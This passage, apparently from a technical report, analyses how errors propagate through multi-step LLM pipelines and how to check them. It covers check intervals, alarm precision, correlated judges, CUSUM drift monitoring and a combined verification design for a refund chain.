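so 10.6% of the errors should survive. The measured figure was 16.2%, and as many as 23.1% passed every check. Some of those must have dropped out of the text without any alarm.

The formula assumes that the checks fail independently, but they clearly did not. The check after the Researcher missed 85 of the 346 errors, and the two later checks caught only 5 of those 85, or 6%, while the formula implies 57%. All three checks used the same matching program, so a number in a format that the program couldn't read could get past all three.

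The last factor, 0.893, is also misleading because it counts wrong figures that earlier corrections had already removed. Only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the Writer's text in that chain. The last check flagged 10.7% of all the planted figures, or more than 40% of those that remained, so the factor doesn't support the study's conclusion that errors become almost unrecoverable once they are part of the Writer's prose.

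The experiment also does not show that a single early check is enough. The check on the Researcher's output flagged 75.4% of the wrong figures, but 70.2% were still in the Analyst's output. The share fell to 24.6% only after the next check repeated the corrections. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it. A program that writes the correct value into the record would be more reliable than a model given a note to do so.

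Later steps can also correct errors themselves if they receive more than the previous output. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) gave every model in a chain the original question and all earlier answers. Over three models, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The models corrected 35% of the claims tracked between steps, but deleted or wrongly "corrected" another 15%. The questions were about general topics such as DNA and black holes, where a model can use what it learned in training. In the refund chain, later steps would need the customer's email, because a model can't learn from training which parcel went missing.

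### How often to check

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a rule for the number of steps between checks. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, that a check costs c times as much as a model step, and that a failed check sends the chain back to the last point that passed. If a chain of n steps has a check every k steps, its expected cost is

T(k) = (n/k) · (k + c) · (1 − ε)^(−k)

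There are n/k segments, each attempt at a segment costs k + c, and a segment needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. When errors are rare, the cost is lowest near

k ≈ √(c/ε)

They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made an error in about 4.9% of steps, and a check took as much work as 0.87 steps, which gives an interval of about four steps between checks. Checking at that interval raised the number of successful chains from 51 to 99 out of 100 and increased the work per chain from 16 steps to the equivalent of about 25.

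The rule assumes a perfect checker, which in this test was a program that could compute the right answer. A real judge would miss some errors, and each of its false alarms would cause an unnecessary repetition. The rule is still a useful guide to how often to run a check, given how much compute it takes. If 1% of steps go wrong and a comparison in code takes a hundredth of the compute of a model step, the best interval between checks is one step. For a judge that takes half the compute of a model step, the best interval is seven steps, which is longer than the whole refund chain. The shop should therefore run the code at every handoff and the judge once.

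Checking every step with a model can add a lot of cost for little gain. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without step-by-step checks and at most 76.2% with them, at more than twice the cost. Much of that cost came from generating several candidate actions at every step for the verifier to choose from, so a check without these extra candidates would be cheaper.

### How many alarms are real

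Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If p is the share of handoffs that are corrupt, r the recall of the check and f its false-alarm rate on clean handoffs, then

precision = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·f]

If 2% of handoffs are corrupt, and the check has a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, then

(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.064 ≈ 0.23

Only about 23% of the alarms are real.

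The false alarms also add up along a chain. If each of 20 clean handoffs has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. To bring this down to 5%, the false-alarm rate per handoff would have to be about 0.26%. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice, one odd but correct phrase may trigger the check at every step, so false alarms would probably cluster in fewer records.

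*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that look for false citations, notes that the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate determines precision at a given error rate. In the example above, the ratio is 15. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to be 49, which a check with 75% recall reaches only if it flags no more than about 1.5% of clean handoffs. *HALLMARK* estimates that if 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine and wrongly flagged.

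Some newer checkers do much better. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested models on 1,161 real peer reviews, 20 of which people had found to contain a false statement. A version of Qwen3 32B trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its alarms were real. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, so about 83% of its alarms were real. These figures are uncertain because the sample had only 20 reviews with errors, but a team that pays staff to read every alarm would clearly prefer Claude Opus 4.7.

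Current models can also be good at checking calculations. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) gave 12 models the inputs of a medical physics calculation and a colleague's result, with or without the working. Five caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with a false alarm rate of at most 4%. At those limits, about a third of the alarms would be real if 2% of handoffs were corrupt. Most of the planted errors were large, so small ones might get through more often. Hiding the working significantly raised false alarms for four of the seven weaker models, which is a reason to give a judge the intermediate record as well as the final result.

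### When several checks agree

As with two back-translators, a second check on each flagged record reduces false alarms, but less so if both checks make the same mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed answers that an automatic verifier had flagged. Real hallucinations made up 26% of the items flagged in only one of the experiment's four arms and 56% of those flagged in all four. A third of the items flagged in all four were the verifier's mistakes.

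Judges from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label whether one sentence entailed another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges are worth

k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)·φ]

independent ones. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that neither a change of model family nor a different style of prompt removed the shared errors.

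The same correlation shows how much a second judge adds. Suppose that two judges each miss 25% of the errors. If they were independent, both would miss 0.25², or about 6%. With correlated misses, the share is

q² + φ·q·(1 − q) = 0.0625 + 0.391 × 0.1875 ≈ 0.136

where q is the share that each misses. So about 14% of the errors would pass both, more than twice as many. Human annotators disagree about many of Kohli's items, and the correlation may be lower for errors as concrete as a missing parcel. But a different kind of check, such as a comparison with the order database, is likely to add more than another judge.

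### Slow drift and the cumulative sum

A check on single records isn't designed to notice that errors are slowly becoming more common, for example after an update to one of the models. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up small increases until they are too large to be chance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this kind of method as a basis for monitoring deployed language models. In its usual textbook form, the rule is

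C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

where x_t is the value measured on day t, μ is its normal level and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The sum C starts at 0, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the shop compares the parcel in each record with the parcel in the customer's email and normally finds a mismatch in 2% of complaints. It sets k to 0.5 percentage points and h to 2.

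| Day | Mismatches | Change before the floor at 0 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.9% | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.3% | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.8% | +0.3 | 2.1 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, whereas a single-day alarm set at 4% would have stayed silent. The floor at 0 stops a long run of good days from hiding a later rise.

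According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), no rule can have a delay below a certain minimum for a given false-alarm rate, and CUSUM approaches that minimum under suitable conditions. CUSUM still needs enough data. With 1,000 complaints a day, chance alone moves the daily share of mismatches by about 0.4 points, which is small enough for the settings above. With 100 a day, it would move the share by about 1.4 points, and the same settings would cause frequent false alarms.

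In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) measured how much data such detectors need. In simulations of 100-turn conversations that started at 80% accuracy, a detector using a single conversation could reliably find only drops of about 50 points or more. Pooling six conversations lowered this threshold to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. A monitor should therefore combine many records instead of looking for a trend in one.

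The choice of measure matters just as much. In Şenol's real conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% as the history grew, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An alarm for inconsistent answers would have missed the decline. Accuracy began falling in the first few turns, so there was no healthy period from which to set μ. The shop should set μ using records that people have checked, and recheck it when the traffic changes, because quality estimates can shift with the length or language of a text. CUSUM can't replace checks on single records, since a few large failures can cause most of the damage without raising the daily average much.

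### Measuring dependence from traffic alone

The mismatch rate requires access to the original email. Hafez and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the messages themselves and captures how strongly each response depends on its prompt. Let S be the previous response, A the new prompt and S′ the response to it. The measure is

ε_A = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S)

Here H(S′ | S) is the uncertainty that remains about the new response once the previous one is known, and I(A; S′ | S) is the part of it that knowing the prompt removes. If one bit of uncertainty remains and knowing the prompt reduces it to 0.8 bits, ε_A is 0.2. A fall in this value could mean that a step has stopped using its input. The same formula can measure how much a response shapes the next prompt.

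To estimate these quantities, the researchers sorted the messages in each conversation into two to four groups of similar meaning. They applied the measure to 58 conversations between one person and various AI assistants, eight between two models, and 2,171 between people playing a game. As a control, they took some of the conversations with models and replaced each message with one from another turn, leaving its neighbours unchanged. The measured dependence fell by 87% to 92%, so the measure is sensitive to which message appears at each turn.

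With so few groups, however, the measure can't detect small changes in content. "Did not receive the second parcel" and "did not receive the parcel" would almost certainly be in the same group. It also can't flag a step that faithfully copies a wrong amount, because that step's output still depends strongly on its input. The measure is better suited to cruder faults, such as a translator that returns the same polite sentence for every complaint.

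Short records are often inconclusive. The prompts had a measurable effect in 36 of the 58 conversations with assistants. In simulations, the method detected a dependence of fixed strength 44% of the time with 100 exchanges and 84% of the time with 250. The refund chain handles each complaint only once, so the shop would have to pool many complaints. The researchers also haven't tested the measure on chains with more than two participants.

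They also haven't run a prospective test, in which a fault begins at a known time and the monitor has to detect it. Until someone has, a shop could record the measure as background information but shouldn't use it to stop payments.

### A combined design for the refund pipeline

Suppose the refund chain has three model steps. The first writes a record from the customer's email, the second tidies the reason for the refund and translates it into German, and the third sets the amount. The shop also has an order database that lists the contents and price of each parcel.

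The shop first saves the original email where no later step can change it. A model other than the one that writes the record then extracts the required content, such as the order number and the missing parcel, and stores it separately. Şenol's results support keeping such facts outside the running text. When the models received a summary of the current state instead of the full conversation, their accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. A program wrote that summary and it was always correct, so a summary extracted by a model would help less.

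Exact checks then run at every handoff. A program compares the order number and total with the database, and after the third step it compares the refund with the price of the missing parcel. If the order had two parcels and the parcel field is blank, the program blocks the payment, which would have stopped the €120 refund.

Such checks need almost no computing time, but somebody has to write and test the rules. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial system of this type, which its developer tested on six simulated business workflows. In an insurance workflow, it stopped a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810. However, 35 of its 94 stops were false alarms caused by faults in the checking software and its rules. For example, it treated an empty list of allergies as missing data, and compared correct refusals with the amount due on a valid claim. When false alarms were counted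 as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with checks than without. Elina recommends that new rules only issue warnings at first.

Differences in number format cause false alarms too. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic number check wrongly flagged 13% of correct outputs in one test, mostly because the value was in a form such as "$X million". The shop's program should therefore convert "€40", "40,00 EUR" and "40.00" to the same number before comparing them.

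After the first and second steps, the program also compares each field of the record with the stored required content. This catches the loss of "second" at either step, additions such as "lost by the courier", and small changes that add up over several steps.

After the translation, an LLM judge reads the email, the record and the German text, together with the list of required content. It reports any item that is missing, changed or less certain than in the email. It can detect a literally translated idiom or a softened complaint, which the exact checks can't. A trained quality estimation model would cost less to run, but its input doesn't specify which omissions matter.

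Finally, the shop runs round trips on a random 2% of complaints. A separate model does the back-translation, and a judge compares the results. This provides a second measure of the translator's quality, but it doesn't protect the other 98% of complaints.

The table gives the extra model calls for 10,000 complaints. The chain itself makes 30,000.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Extra calls |
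|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks | Wrong order number, total or refund | False statements that break no rule | 0 |
| Comparison with the stored original | Lost parcel, invented cause | Anything the extracting model misread | 10,000 |
| Judge after translation | Literal idioms, lost hedges, softened tone | Small changes it overlooks | 10,000 |
| Round trips on 2% | A general decline in translation quality | Literal idioms, most individual errors | 400 |

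The checks increase the number of calls by about two thirds. Extraction and judging account for nearly all of the increase, so a shop with less money could use the judge only for large refunds.

Three of these checks rely on language models to interpret the complaint, so they miss some of the same errors. If the customer writes "the one with the shoes never came, only the coat" and the models take the coat to be missing, the comparison and the judge may both pass the record. The exact check would then pass an €80 refund, because it verifies the sum but takes the parcel from the same record. The round trip wouldn't catch the error either, because it only tests the translation.

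A model that does a task well isn't necessarily good at checking it. In Nusrat's test, Claude Opus 5.5 applied a correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but accepted 6 of 20 results that lacked it. The shop should test a model as a checker before using it as one.

The response to an alarm should depend on which check raised it. After an exact mismatch, the program can restore the right order number or total from the database and repeat the later steps. If the parcel is missing, the chain should return to the email, and if the second attempt fails too, a clerk should decide. An alarm from the judge alone is more likely to be false, so a clerk should compare the email with the German text before anything changes. Most importantly, the payment has to wait until all checks have finished, because otherwise the last check would be as ineffective as the final one in *The Hallucination Snowball*.

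The shop can run the CUSUM rule on the daily alarm rates of the first three checks. At 1,000 complaints a day, the sample gives only 20 round trips, so the shop should pool them weekly or take a larger sample after a model update.

To measure the shared blind spots, the shop can plant 200 realistic errors in copies of old complaints and record which checks miss each one. If the comparison and the judge each miss 50 errors, and their misses are independent, they would both miss about 12 or 13 of the same ones. If they both miss the same 27, as the correlation among Kohli's judges would imply, the shop would gain more from a new exact rule or a clerk's spot checks than from a third judge.
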